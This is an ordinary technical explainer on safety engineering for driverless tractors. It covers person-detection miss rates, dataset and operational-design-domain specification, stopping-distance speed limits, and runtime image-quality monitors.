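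Cai and Koutsoukos describe scenes by a few underlying conditions, such as the amount of rain, instead of by pixels. Tractor makers could compare these conditions easily, but the comparison would cover only those that someone thought to record.

These bounds do not apply to a single image, because both sides of each bound are averages. Even if *P* and *Q* were identical, the bounds would guarantee only that the field miss rate equals the expected miss rate in testing. A trained network normally gives the same output each time it processes the same image, so if it misses a person in brown against brown soil, it misses them every time that image comes up. A 1% miss rate measures how common such images are, not the chance of missing the person in a particular one.

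### Familiar images and correct answers

If familiarity does not guarantee a correct answer, a monitor that only checks for familiarity can let errors through. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make this objection with a pair of definitions. An out-of-distribution input is an image unlike those the training distribution would produce. An out-of-model-scope input is an image on which a particular network gives the wrong answer. If *f*(*x*) is the network's answer for image *x* and Ω(*x*) is the truth, the model's scope is:

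*D*(*f*) = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) }

Whether an image is out-of-distribution depends only on the data. The scope depends on the network as well, so retraining can change it even if the data stay the same. On a tractor, the two properties could combine like this:

| | Network correct | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar image** | A worker stands on green grass at noon. | A worker in a brown jacket stands on bare soil, as in many training images. |
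| **Unfamiliar image** | A person in a red coat stands on snow, which no training image shows. | A person lies in thick dust, which no training image shows. |

A tractor that accepts every familiar image keeps driving towards the person in the brown jacket. If it also rejects every unfamiliar image, it stops in the snow, even though the network would have detected the person there and correctly recognised an empty snowy field as empty. Guérin and colleagues call wrongly accepting an image a loss of safety and wrongly rejecting one a loss of availability.

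Experiments on standard collections of small photographs supported the argument. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, although no images can be closer to the training data. It correctly classified 93.7% of unaltered test images, but accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2% and finally 37.9% as the images were made brighter. These figures don't show where the images leave the distribution, so someone has to choose that point.

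The team then used their knowledge of where each image came from to simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which rejected every outside image and accepted every inside one. They tested it on 27 sets of outside images and two types of network. Where the outside images showed unfamiliar kinds of object, it still let through more than 7% of the network's errors in most experiments. It let through a larger share when the outside images were blurred, brightened or maliciously altered versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

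The 7% figure does not apply to a tractor, because the networks classified whole images rather than detecting people in a field, and because the share of errors that get through depends on the researchers' mix of familiar and unfamiliar images. Whatever the mix, a single error on a familiar image is enough to refute the assumption that familiar images are safe.

Guérin and colleagues accept that networks usually do well on images like their training data and worse on images less like it, so familiarity is a useful rough guide to how well a network will do. They also think most existing detectors can stay as they are, provided researchers judge them by the errors they catch.

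Checking whether an image lies within the model's scope requires the right answer for that image, which is not available while a tractor is working. *Trust Your Generator* (2024), which adopts the same definitions and treats the problem as part of SOTIF, says that the new term is clearer but the original problem remains unsolved. Before release, makers can check a network's answers on labelled images. Beyond those images, they know no more about its scope than about its error rate, and on this point the data-as-specification argument is sound.

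### A rare group inside a good average

An average can look good while the network fails a small group badly. Suppose 1% of the people in the test images are lying down. The network misses 40% of them and 1% of everyone else. The overall miss rate is then:

0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 1% = 0.40% + 0.99% = 1.39%

Out of 10,000 people, 100 are lying down. The network misses 40 of these 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, which gives an overall miss rate of 1.39%. If the makers had set a limit of 1.5% for the overall miss rate, this network would pass.

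Relying on the average can also lead the makers to choose the wrong improvement. Halving the miss rate for people lying down, to 20%, lowers the overall miss rate to 1.19%. Halving the rate for everyone else, to 0.5%, lowers it to about 0.9%. A team that compares networks by their averages would choose the second network, which still misses 40 of every 100 people lying down.

People lying down are also the least able to get out of the way. Suppose each miss lasts for the tractor's whole approach, and nine in ten of the 99 missed people who are not lying down notice the machine and step aside. The tractor would then hit about 10 of them and all 40 who are lying down, so a group that makes up 1% of the people in the images would account for about 80% of those hit.

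All of this can happen without any shift between the test data and the field. In this example, the training distribution includes people lying down, so the total variation distance can be zero. If a shift raises the share of people lying down in the field to 5%, the miss rate rises to 2.95%.

The remedy is to set a limit for each group. If *p*(*g*) is the share of group *g* in the test data and *R*(*g*) its miss rate, the overall rate is the weighted sum:

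*R*(*P*) = Σ *p*(*g*) *R*(*g*)

The groups' shares are different in the field, but the overall miss rate is a weighted average of the groups' miss rates, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. If the network misses at most 2% of every group, it misses at most 2% of people in any mixture of those groups. The makers then don't need to know how often people lie down in fields, but they still need the images within each group to resemble those in the field. They also have to identify the groups themselves, because neither a large dataset nor a low average loss will show that people lying down need a separate limit.

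### Starting from the hazard

Engineers can find such groups by starting from the hazard. They ask how the tractor could injure someone, identify the case of a person who has collapsed in its path, and require the network to detect people lying on the ground. If the dataset contains too few examples of this, they consider it insufficient, even if it closely matches what the cameras usually record.

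*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) follows this order. It extends the car standards for functional safety and SOTIF to systems that use AI. Hazard and risk analysis are outside its scope because the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle do that work and pass safety requirements down to the AI system. Dataset requirements come after those safety requirements. Its stated scope, like that of ISO 21448, covers only series-production road vehicles, so a tractor maker would again have to apply it outside that scope.

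Abbaspour and colleagues stress that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a link in both directions between each AI safety requirement and its dataset requirements. Someone who asks why a dataset must contain 500 people lying down can trace that requirement back to an accident. If the tractor's top speed increases and it must detect people from further away, engineers can use the same link to find which images they need to replace or add.

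In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a stop sign detector. He starts with how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable. Allowing for braking distance and the number of pictures the car takes of each sign, he derives a requirement to detect and correctly locate stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of images. He turns this and two related requirements into a minimum score that the network must reach across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

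Hawkins specifies the data only after that. The images must represent what the car's camera will record and show signs found on British roads. Each bounding box must enclose the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. Every type of sign needs the same number of examples, because the signs that matter most for safety tend to be rare in ordinary recordings. The data must also include examples of every viable combination of the listed conditions.

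*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers can apply hazard analysis to the dataset itself. In a method called HAZOP, they examine the dataset using guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong". For the tractor, they might find under "no" that no image shows a person at night, under "less" that few children appear, and under "wrong" that some labellers drew a box around only the visible half of a person.

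Test images must be independent of training images. At ten pictures a second, neighbouring frames from a tractor are almost identical. If one goes into the training set and the next into the test set, the network can score well by recognising a scene it has already seen.

### Limits of the hazard-led approach

An approach that starts from the hazard still depends on data. Hawkins gives six lists of conditions, three with four settings each and three with three, which makes 1,728 combinations. His example dataset has about 52,000 images and 43 types of sign. Covering every combination for every type would take more than 74,000 images, even with just one image of each, although some combinations may be impossible. The analysis of his data found too few examples of heavy rain, and artificial images filled the gap. Whoever designs the artificial rain therefore decides part of what the network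 learns about rain.

The numbers at the top of the chain are uncertain too. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, ISO/PAS 8800 has the same gap as ISO 21448, because it assumes someone has already turned the risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance figures for the AI system. ISO concedes that it cannot give detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, because the applications vary too much and the technology changes too quickly.

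Recordings may also contain hazards that the engineers did not think of. A few weeks of filming might show that drivers crawl under the implement to clear a blockage. Gauerhof derives the safety requirements first and judges the training data against them, but she also proposes refining the requirements throughout development. She accepts that a specification alone cannot guide the testing of a learned function, and recommends monitoring for inputs that differ strongly from the training and test data.

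Lee and colleagues, however, rely on more than the training distribution. Their monitor compares its confidence in an image with a minimum performance threshold for safe operation. That threshold depends on how much risk people will accept, which cannot be determined from how often different scenes appear in the training data. They also intend the monitor to work on images outside that distribution, so they do not treat unfamiliar images as unsafe by definition.

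Engineers can write a testable requirement for detecting people, even though nobody can write a rule that picks them out by their pixel values, so the argument that the training data are the specification goes too far. "Detect 99 of 100 people lying within 15 metres in daylight" is clear enough to test, because the testers can recognise a person themselves. Such a requirement has to come from the hazard analysis. The data then determine whether the makers can show that the tractor meets it, and in which conditions. A tractor can still behave unacceptably in conditions that are well represented in the training data. It may also behave well in conditions outside the training distribution, but nobody can vouch for it there.

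### What a dataset specification for a field machine would list

Hawkins's method suggests that a tractor maker should list the conditions to cover before collecting images, and justify each one by linking it to a possible accident. These conditions would differ from those on a road.

| Condition | Values to list | Connection to an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | Wheat, maize, rapeseed, grass, bare soil | Tall or dense crops hide more of a person. |
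| Growth stage | Seedlings, half height, full height, stubble | A kneeling adult is in plain view among seedlings and mostly hidden in ripe wheat. |
| Season | Each period in which the machine works | Clothing, soil moisture and dust change over the year. |
| Posture | Standing, bending, kneeling, lying | People on the ground are harder to detect and slower to get away. |
| Age | Small children, older children, adults | Children cover fewer pixels and may not understand the danger. |
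| Light | Overcast, high sun, low sun ahead, dusk | Glare and darkness reduce contrast. |
| Region | Each area where the maker sells the machine | Soil colour, field edges and work clothes vary. |

If the makers list four seasons and three regions, the table gives 11,520 combinations. At 100 people per combination, they would need more than 1.1 million labelled examples, about 15 times as many as in the orchard dataset of Pezzementi and colleagues. They can drop impossible combinations, such as ripe wheat in a northern January. They then have to use the hazard analysis to identify which of the rest need their own minimum number of images and their own limit on missed detections. A child lying in half-grown maize would probably be one.

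The specification should also set a minimum number of different people, since thousands of pictures of the same few people teach a network little about anyone else. It should state the camera model, the camera's height on the tractor, and how labellers should treat a person who is almost completely hidden. The makers should reserve whole fields and days for the test, instead of individual frames, to keep it independent.

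If the makers cannot collect images for some condition, they may be able to exclude it from the operational design domain, for example by forbidding the tractor to work at dusk or in tall maize, or by not selling it in a region. They cannot exclude a posture or an age this way, because they do not control who walks into a field or falls down there. Unless a fence or some other measure reliably keeps people out, the dataset has to include children and people on the ground, however hard those images are to get.

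## How is a safe envelope for a field machine written down?

A safe envelope for a driverless tractor combines the operational design domain (ODD), the images in which the network reliably detects people, and the speeds from which the tractor can stop in time. The makers can forbid work at dusk or in tall maize, but such limits protect people only if they match what the camera can see and how fast the tractor is moving.

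The parts of a safe envelope have to agree. Suppose the ODD allows work in dust, the network detects people in dust only within 5 metres, and the tractor needs 8 metres to stop. The tractor can then hit someone while meeting every written condition. The makers could forbid dusty work, improve the network or lower the speed limit in dust.

### A proposal for describing the conditions

The car industry uses operational design domains (ODDs) to specify where and when an automated driving function may operate, for example on motorways in dry weather. Fraunhofer IESE's *Pioneering situation aware autonomy and safety* recommends the same approach off-road, where conditions vary so much that engineers need to divide the problem into smaller ones. But *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (Happich, Grever and Schöning, 2025) reported that farming had no standard way to write an ODD at the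 start of 2025.

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, November 2025) proposes the Ag-ODD Framework for describing the operational design domain of farm machinery. Felske and Redenius work for CLAAS E-Systems, part of the German farm machinery maker CLAAS, and their two co-authors work at universities of applied sciences in Kempten and Osnabrück. The framework is not a standard. The team demonstrated it on paper with two simplified examples, cultivation and wheat harvesting, but did not test it on a machine.

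They give three reasons why a car's ODD does not suit a farm. Farm machines have unusual shapes, and a towed sprayer can be more than 48 metres wide. The work also changes the field while the machine is in it. Finally, farm machines usually travel at no more than 20 km/h, so they can stop within a short distance.

The work starts with a use case, a short description of the task and its surroundings, such as "tilling a wheat stubble field". From this, engineers derive the functional requirements and the capabilities of the system, and carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment. These inputs depend on one another and on the ODD, so engineers have to repeat these steps several times. For example, they cannot assess the hazards without knowing whether the tractor works at night, and the assessment may lead them to forbid night work.

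The engineers then sort the conditions into four categories. Process covers the agricultural work. Scenery covers soil, crops, slopes and other features that people could alter with finite effort. Environment includes weather, light, season, radio reception and dust from the work. Dynamic objects are people, animals, vehicles and anything else that might move.

### A field that changes during the work

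A combine harvester turns a field of standing wheat into stubble, whereas a car leaves the road looking much the same. Felske and colleagues describe changes like the harvester's with condition-dependent variables. Each has a starting value, one or more events that cause the change, and an end value. In their wheat example, the crop is 40 to 60 cm high until the harvester reaches it and 5 to 25 cm high afterwards. The stubble can then be the starting point of another change, in which a tractor with a cultivator turns it into tilled soil.

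One field can contain both uncut wheat and stubble, and uncut wheat hides far more of a kneeling person than stubble does. An operational design domain (ODD) that gave a single crop height for the whole field would be wrong for part of it.

### What the list leaves out

An ODD also needs a rule for conditions it doesn't mention. A restrictive list excludes everything not on it, while a permissive list includes everything not expressly ruled out. Felske and colleagues took both terms from ASAM OpenODD, a format for describing the ODDs of cars, and combined them so that, by default, the ODD as a whole is restrictive but every item on it is permissive. If the list does not mention snow or any broader heading that includes it, the tractor is not allowed to work in snow. If the list includes "fields in Europe" and says no more, then steep fields, stony fields and fields beside schools are all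 allowed.

Engineers can narrow an item by adding levels of detail, such as "fields in Europe with slopes up to 10%". This keeps the list short, because they don't have to name every kind of field. But a broad item can include a hazard that nobody considered.

The wheat example shows how easily this can happen. In one scenario, a low sun may cause glare. The revised list sets limits on fog, heavy rain, dust and humidity but not on the sun. It also contains the permissive item "all weather conditions", and the team counts sunlight as a weather-related factor. So by their own rule, a harvester driving into the glare is still inside its ODD. They stress that the list is unfinished, but the omission shows why a safety team might prefer to make light and weather restrictive throughout.

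### Checking the ODD against scenarios

To find such gaps, the engineers write scenarios and compare them with the ODD. They use a seven-layer model, with six layers adapted from PEGASUS, a method for testing automated cars. Felske and colleagues added the seventh layer for the agricultural process. Most of the examples below come from their scenarios.

| Layer | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
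| 1 | Shape and state of the ground | A rectangular stubble field |
| 2 | Infrastructure and fixed surroundings | Woods around the field |
| 3 | Temporary changes | A construction site at the edge |
| 4 | Objects | A pedestrian crossing the field |
| 5 | Environment | Dusk |
| 6 | Digital information | A planned route |
| 7 | Process | A cultivator turning stubble into tilled soil |

The layers work as a checklist, so a team that has thought about weather and people does not forget the construction site. However, they leave some room for interpretation. Felske and colleagues put dust in the objects layer in one scenario and apparently in the environment layer in another, so two teams could file the same hazard under different layers.

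If the comparison shows that a scenario breaks a restrictive limit, the engineers have to change either the scenario or the limit. If it shows that no scenario covers some part of the ODD, they write more scenarios or remove that part. After each change, they review the requirements, capabilities and hazard analysis again. They finish when they can find no further scenario that would require a change.

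That stopping rule depends on which scenarios the writers think of, so it cannot rule out the unknown hazardous scenarios that ISO 21448 is concerned with. The team also uses "verified" to mean that the ODD and the scenarios agree, which is not evidence that the tractor detects people. That evidence has to come from tests of the machine, which should include people of varied skin tone, body size, clothing and behaviour, as well as conditions beyond the ODD's limits.

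### Following one example

The first description in the cultivation example is broad. A tractor works day and night on stubble fields anywhere in Europe, unless rain, snow or hail is falling. The stubble may be up to 15 cm high and the soil of any type. People are the only objects the tractor must detect.

The team compares this description with four scenarios. One is set in the foothills of the Austrian Alps, so the team limits the slope to 10%. In another, a pedestrian crosses a snow-covered field. The first description ruled out falling snow but not snow on the ground, so the team also excludes snow-covered and frozen soil. They also restrict the function to one tractor model, Tractor X, with implements up to 10 metres wide.

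In a further scenario, a very tall person stands at the edge of the field, partly hidden by crop residue. The team supposes that the software might mistake anyone 2 metres or taller for a tree, and removes such people from the ODD. The limitation is invented, but a real team should not copy the remedy, because makers cannot exclude people by height, age or posture. A tractor can measure a slope and turn back, but it would have to detect the tall person to determine that it had left its ODD. KAN's *Driverless*, a position that German occupational safety bodies agreed in 2025, points out that the danger zones of these machines are generally open to the public, and calls for detection that also covers children and people with impaired ability.

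Two more scenarios follow, one in dense fog in Denmark and one beside a lake in Poland, where a man is sitting on an old well. The team concludes that collecting data for every environment in Europe would be too complex. They restrict the tractor to Germany and a single implement, and exclude operation in visibility below 50 metres.

The result is much easier to test than "cultivating in Europe". Each limit is supposed to have a documented reason, but Felske and colleagues leave the reasons out of their wheat example. A reader cannot tell why they exclude dust at a visibility of 50 metres or less but fog only at 25 metres or less, although they describe dust as behaving much like fog. Their wheat list also has no speed limit for safety, and they discuss the harvester's speed only as something to adjust to the amount of crop. Speed affects how far the machine travels before it stops, and nobody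 can judge whether a given visibility is enough without knowing that distance.

### From detection distance to speed limit

Suppose a tractor is moving at speed *v* when its camera system detects a person. For a reaction time *t*, the software processes the detection and the brakes build up pressure, while the tractor continues at full speed and covers a distance *vt*. It then slows at a constant rate *a*. Stopping takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*). The total stopping distance is:

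*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

For example, a tractor with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 3 m/s² needs about 7.9 metres to stop from 20 km/h (5.56 m/s). It covers 2.8 metres before it starts to brake and 5.1 metres while braking. That is short compared with a car's stopping distance on a motorway, but the detector in the Bavarian trials performed badly in heavy dust even at 10 metres.

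Solving the equation for *v* gives the highest speed from which the tractor can stop within a distance *d*:

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

If dust cuts the reliable detection distance to 5 metres, the speed limit is 4.18 m/s, or about 15 km/h. A tractor that keeps going at 20 km/h would still be moving when it reached the person.

Even 15 km/h is too fast for a real machine, because the calculation lets the camera itself come to rest exactly where the person is standing. The bonnet or a front-mounted implement reaches the person before the camera does, and the tractor should stop some distance short of them. If *r* is the distance of reliable detection, measured from the camera, *o* the overhang in front of the camera and *m* the safety margin, the condition becomes:

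*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *o* + *m* ≤ *r*

Published margins are small. ARRNet's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), from a British network on farm robot regulation, requires a clearance of at least 0.3 metres. COVR's *Test Mobile Platform to Maintain a Separation Distance* (2021), a test protocol from a European robot safety project, uses 0.5 metres as an example. With an overhang of 1.5 metres and a margin of 0.5 metres, 3 of the 5 metres remain for stopping, and the speed limit falls to 10.8 km/h.

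Weaker braking lowers it further. Loose or wet soil gives the tyres less grip, and a heavy implement without its own brakes pushes the tractor forward. *ANN‐PID based automatic braking control system for small agricultural tractors* tested an automatic brake on compacted soil, tilled soil and asphalt, with terrain as one of the controller's inputs. The next table keeps the reaction time at 0.5 seconds and varies only the deceleration.

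| Deceleration | Stopping distance from 20 km/h | Speed limit with 5 m to stop | Speed limit with 3 m to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 7.9 m | 15.0 km/h | 10.8 km/h |
| 2 m/s² | 10.5 m | 12.9 km/h | 9.4 km/h |
| 1.5 m/s² | 13.1 m | 11.5 km/h | 8.4 km/h |

The middle row roughly matches braking downhill. On a 10% downhill gradient, gravity reduces deceleration by about 1 m/s², so a tractor that brakes at 3 m/s² on level ground brakes at only about 2 m/s². The slope limit in the cultivation example is therefore also a limit on speed, even though a slope doesn't necessarily make the image worse.

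A slow reaction lowers the safe speed about as much as weak brakes do. ARRNet allows at most half a second from detection to control action, but the brakes then need time to take hold, and the software may wait for several successive detections before it reacts. If all this takes a full second instead of half a second, the speed limit for stopping within 5 metres drops from 15.0 to 11.7 km/h. The reaction time can also vary during work. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), part 2 of the revised ISO 18497, lists other programs running on the same processor as a possible cause of delay.

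With a wide implement, the person in its path may also be far to one side of the camera. The outer end of a 10-metre implement is 5 metres from the centre line. If a camera on the centre line detects people only within 5 metres, it first detects someone in line with that end when they are directly beside the camera. A front-mounted implement would already have hit them, however slowly the tractor was moving. With a trailed implement, the distance left for stopping is the gap between the camera and the implement behind it. KAN therefore wants makers to assess the tractor and its implement as one combination.

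Because the inputs are uncertain, testers should check the calculated limit on the machine. Under the COVR protocol, they drive the machine at an obstacle in the worst conditions expected in use, at up to 110% of the planned speed. In the illustration, that means 22 km/h instead of 20, which lengthens the stopping distance by 17%, to 9.3 metres. If the machine stops too close to the obstacle, the testers reduce the speed slightly and repeat the test. Once it stops far enough away, they repeat the measurement ten times at that speed. COVR recommends that a safety system then prevent the machine from exceeding the tested speed.

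### What a farmer can check and what the network needs

The speed calculation requires a distance of reliable detection, but the ODD states conditions such as "no dense fog". ISO considers it especially important that both the maker and the operator know the limits of the sensors. A farmer can see fog from the farmyard, but can't see how much contrast the network will have to distinguish a brown coat from bare soil 8 metres in front of the camera.

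Even when visibility is measured, the distance at which a camera can detect a person also depends on how much that person contrasts with the soil. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which the air removes 95% of the light in a beam. By the formula for dust and fog given earlier, a visibility of 50 metres corresponds to an extinction coefficient β of about 0.06 per metre. If, as a simplification, we assume that the network needs a difference of 10 brightness units between a person and the soil, it can detect someone in dark clothes who differs from the soil by 60 units in clean air up to 30 metres away, but someone in a brown coat who differs by 15 units only up to 6.8 metres away.

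At 20 km/h, the tractor needs 7.9 metres to stop, or 9.9 metres with the overhang and margin. It would stop in time for the first person but hit the second, although visibility met the 50-metre limit for both. Protecting the person in the brown coat would take a speed limit of about 14.6 km/h. The makers could also require better visibility, but in this example a person who differs from the soil by less than 10 units is undetectable even in perfectly clear air.

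Other measurements have similar weaknesses. COVR's example of a test record lists 10,000 lux of light, 30 milligrams of dust per cubic metre and a "low" fog level. The lux value measures the amount of light but not its direction, so it cannot show whether the sun is behind the tractor or shining into the lens. The dust value measures mass, but finer particles block more light for the same mass. "Low" fog may mean different things to different testers.

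A simple condition can also be too strict. In the cultivation example, a light drizzle breaks the rule against precipitation, so the tractor stands idle. But if the lens stays dry, the images may still be good, and in that case stopping the tractor doesn't make anyone safer.

Conditions can also change after someone checks them. A farmer might check for fog at six in the evening, but the cultivation example allows work around the clock. By three in the morning, fog may have formed in a hollow at the far end of the field, or dew on the lens. The tractor's own dust can change the view within seconds. The machine itself has to check for conditions that change this quickly, for example with a runtime monitor.

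Makers can close part of the gap by replacing a vague condition with one the machine can calculate. "No low sun" is hard for a farmer to apply because the tractor turns round at the end of every pass. But the tractor can use the time, its position and its heading to calculate whether the sun is low and in front of the camera. It could then cultivate only in the direction that keeps the sun behind it.

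Someone first has to find out how most conditions affect detection. Happich and colleagues describe a list that a working group of the German machinery association VDMA is drawing up for this purpose. It relates crop type, soil condition, field topology and similar factors to a small number of features relevant to sensors. The last step, relating those features to the network's performance, is also difficult. MIRMI names the complex relationship between image quality and the AI model's performance as a challenge in the Munich project, and Steinhauser and colleagues found that image quality measures differ in how closely they track a detector's performance.

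The table below shows an example extract from a written envelope, with illustrative values. The speed limits are calculated with the formula above and rounded down. They assume level ground, a 0.5-second reaction time, a 1.5-metre overhang, a 0.5-metre margin, and deceleration of 3 m/s² on dry soil and 1.5 m/s² on wet soil.

| Condition | How to check it | Reliable detection of a person in brown clothes | Speed limit |
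|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, dry soil | Farmer before the start, image monitor during work | 10 m | 20 km/h |
| Clear air, wet soil | Farmer before the start, wheel slip during work | 10 m | 15 km/h |
| Dust from the tractor's own work, dry soil | Image monitor | 5 m | 10 km/h |
| Low sun ahead | Time, position and heading | Not demonstrated | No driving in this direction |

The detection distances are the hardest entries to fill in. Each must hold for the least visible person the makers intend to protect, including someone lying down, and for every combination of light, soil and dust that the row allows. According to Happich and colleagues, standardising sensor tests becomes harder as the working group gets closer to real field conditions, because these are more varied and less predictable.

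## How can the machine tell that its images are no longer good enough?

A driverless tractor can check its own images with a runtime monitor, a component that runs alongside the detector and estimates whether the detector's results are still trustworthy. In the field, the monitor has no correct answers to compare those results with, so it relies on indirect signs, such as blur, a large white patch or unusual activity inside the network. Engineers working on farm machines first expressed these signs as formulas and later trained models to recognise them.

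### Rules that an inspector can read

In 2017, Ingibergsson, Kraft and Schultz, of CLAAS E-Systems and the University of Southern Denmark, proposed six rules for checking images from a field machine's camera in *Explicit Image Quality Detection Rules for Functional Safety in Computer Vision*. They wanted a method that could pass certification. Inspectors who certify safety software often read its code, and they can follow a rule that counts dark pixels but not the millions of numbers inside a neural network. It is also hard to prove that a neural network's training examples cover everything the camera will normally see.

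Three of the rules use a histogram, which sorts the pixels into bins by brightness and counts how many fall into each.

| Rule | What it calculates | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Filled bins | Share of bins with more than 100 pixels | Wrong exposure |
| Bin distribution | Pixels in the fullest bin minus pixels in the emptiest, divided by all pixels | Covered lens |
| Bin fill | Pixels in the fullest bin divided by all pixels | Wrong exposure |
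| Frequency ratio | Share of the image's energy left after a filter removes gradual changes in brightness | Blur |
| Connected areas | Size of the largest continuous patch that is almost black or almost white | Sun in the picture, covered lens |
| Optical flow | Share of the image that has moved since the previous one | Frozen picture |

The last rule detects a camera that keeps sending the same picture. This is an ordinary fault, so the rules support functional safety as well as SOTIF.

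In the main experiment, each rule has two thresholds, which sort images into good, warning and bad. After a warning, the machine can slow down or rely more on other sensors instead of stopping. The best thresholds for judging sharpness with the bin fill rule were 0.1076 and 0.5106. Some of the team's images measured 752 by 480 pixels, or 360,960 pixels in total. If low sun turned 200,000 of those pixels pure white, their share of the total would be 0.55, which is above the upper threshold, so the rule would class the image as bad.

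The team tested the rules on 406 images from a camera on the front of a farm machine, which they had graded by hand for sharpness, exposure, covering and general usability. The bin fill rule was best at judging usability. Of the images it accepted, 98.3% were good, and it rejected no good ones. The scoring was lenient, because the team did not count a wrong verdict as an error if the image's grade was right next to the boundary between two classes.

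Other results are weaker than they look. Three of the six rules also accepted every good image when judging usability, and 83.7% of the images they accepted were good. But the team had graded 340 of the 406 images, also 83.7%, as 3 or better out of 5 for usability, so a rule that accepted everything would have scored the same. For under-exposure, all the rules they tried scored 100%, because with only three grades, the lenient scoring could not count any answer as wrong. Ingibergsson and colleagues noticed the under-exposure problem themselves. They called the dataset too small and too skewed for definite conclusions, and had not yet linked the rules to a hazard analysis.

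Some later monitors for cars also use a few understandable quantities. Bauer (2023) selected a few image features that detect dirt on a car's camera lens and distinguish between types of dirt, even with few training images. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that learns human-readable rules from data. For example, a rule might be that perception is unreliable when rain is fairly heavy and the object is far away. Engineers can check whether such a rule makes sense, although it does not always give the right answer.

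### Judging an image by what the detector can do with it

The grades in the 2017 study record how usable an image looked to a person, which may differ from how usable it is for a detector. *Image quality and object detection performance* (2024) cites evidence that the quality people perceive can differ from quality measured by computer vision performance. Pezzementi and colleagues saw detection collapse after changes that people could barely notice, and a monitor trained on human grades would accept those images.

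Engineers can grade images by running the detector on them. *Object Detection Quality* did this for road images with real defects such as lens flare and motion blur. Its measure predicts how often detectors will fail on an image and does not need a clean version of the same scene for comparison.

This kind of grade is specific to one detector, so if the makers retrain the tractor's network on dusty images, they also have to adjust the monitor. The 2024 study of image quality therefore examined detectors trained only on good images separately from those also trained on poorer ones.

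### The image quality safety model

The image quality safety model (IQSM) from Munich applies this idea to farm machines. It estimates from a camera image how confident the machine can be that the camera can perform a specific detection task safely. If that confidence falls below a set threshold, the model classes the image as unsafe and can alert an operator or trigger another action. Because the estimate is specific to a task, the same hazy image might be good enough for detecting a parked trailer but too poor for detecting a child.

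Building a model like this takes a supply of bad images, a rule for labelling them and a threshold.

Bad images are hard to get, and MIRMI lists generating realistic ones among the difficulties of the Munich work. In general, engineers can either spray water and mud on a real lens, which gives realistic images but takes a long time, or add the effect by computer. Artificial fog is easy to make with the formula for dust and fog given earlier, and its thickness is known exactly. But a model trained only on artificial fog may learn to rely on a pattern that the software produces and real fog lacks.

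The label has to show whether the detector still works. Suppose a tractor travels at 20 km/h and has to detect people 10 metres away in 99% of images. Engineers could photograph many people at that distance, add fog in steps and count how many the detector finds at each step. The results below are invented.

| Extinction coefficient β | Visibility | People detected at 10 m | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
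| 0.02 per metre | 150 m | 99.8% | Safe |
| 0.06 per metre | 50 m | 99.2% | Safe |
| 0.10 per metre | 30 m | 96% | Unsafe |
| 0.20 per metre | 15 m | 70% | Unsafe |

The labels apply to only one speed. At 10 km/h, the tractor in the earlier example only needs to detect people within 5 metres, so the third row might be safe. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) recommend using the hazard analysis to identify the situations, such as particular speeds and distances, in which an error is dangerous. According to their survey, nobody had yet done this for monitors of learned perception.

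Engineers can also label each image separately. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) calls an image unsafe if the detector misses at least one person in it. A person counts as missed if no predicted box overlaps the true box by at least half of the area the two boxes cover together.

This definition suits street scenes full of people but works poorly in a field, where almost every image is empty. A detector cannot miss anyone in an empty image, so even an image taken through thick mud would count as safe. The label should instead reflect whether the detector would find a person if one were standing there. Engineers therefore have to place people or mannequins in front of the degraded camera, then give empty images taken under the same conditions the same label.

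The threshold decides how the monitor balances its two errors. Let *c* be the probability that an image is safe, *H* the harm of driving on with an unsafe image and *S* the cost of an unnecessary stop. Driving on has an expected cost of (1 − *c*)*H*, and stopping has an expected cost of *cS*. Stopping is the better choice if:

*c* < *H* / (*H* + *S*)

If the makers rate the harm as 999 times as bad as a stop, the threshold is 0.999. This calculation works only if the confidence values are accurate, so that about one in 1,000 images with a confidence of 0.999 is unsafe. Ferreira and colleagues point out that neural networks often produce confidence values that are far too high. Makers can avoid this problem by setting the threshold from error rates on separate images. Zimmermann and colleagues chose theirs to give a false-alarm rate of 5%. A safety team might prefer to limit how many unsafe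 images get through and accept the false alarms that result.

Lee and colleagues reported a validation accuracy of about 90% for the first version of the IQSM in 2024. They tested the 2025 version on 1,592 images that were clear, dirty, foggy, covered in raindrops or over-exposed. It sorted them into safe and unsafe with accuracies between 97.6% and 98.9%, or between about 18 and 38 errors if each figure applies to the whole set. The improvement may not come entirely from a better model, because the two versions were evaluated differently. The team's fault management system, also from 2025, reached about 98% in predefined hazardous scenarios.

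### What an accuracy of 98% can hide

Accuracy treats both kinds of error as equal, although accepting an unsafe image can kill someone and rejecting a safe one usually causes a short delay. The monitor's sensitivity (the share of unsafe images it rejects) and specificity (the share of safe images it accepts) are more useful measures.

Suppose the monitor rejects 98% of unsafe images and accepts 98% of safe ones, and 5% of the tractor's images are unsafe. Out of 10,000 images, it would reject 490 of the 500 unsafe ones and miss 10. It would also reject 190 of the 9,500 safe ones. At ten images a second, 10,000 images take less than 17 minutes, so there would be a false alarm every five seconds on average, too often for the tractor to stop each time and still get its work done.

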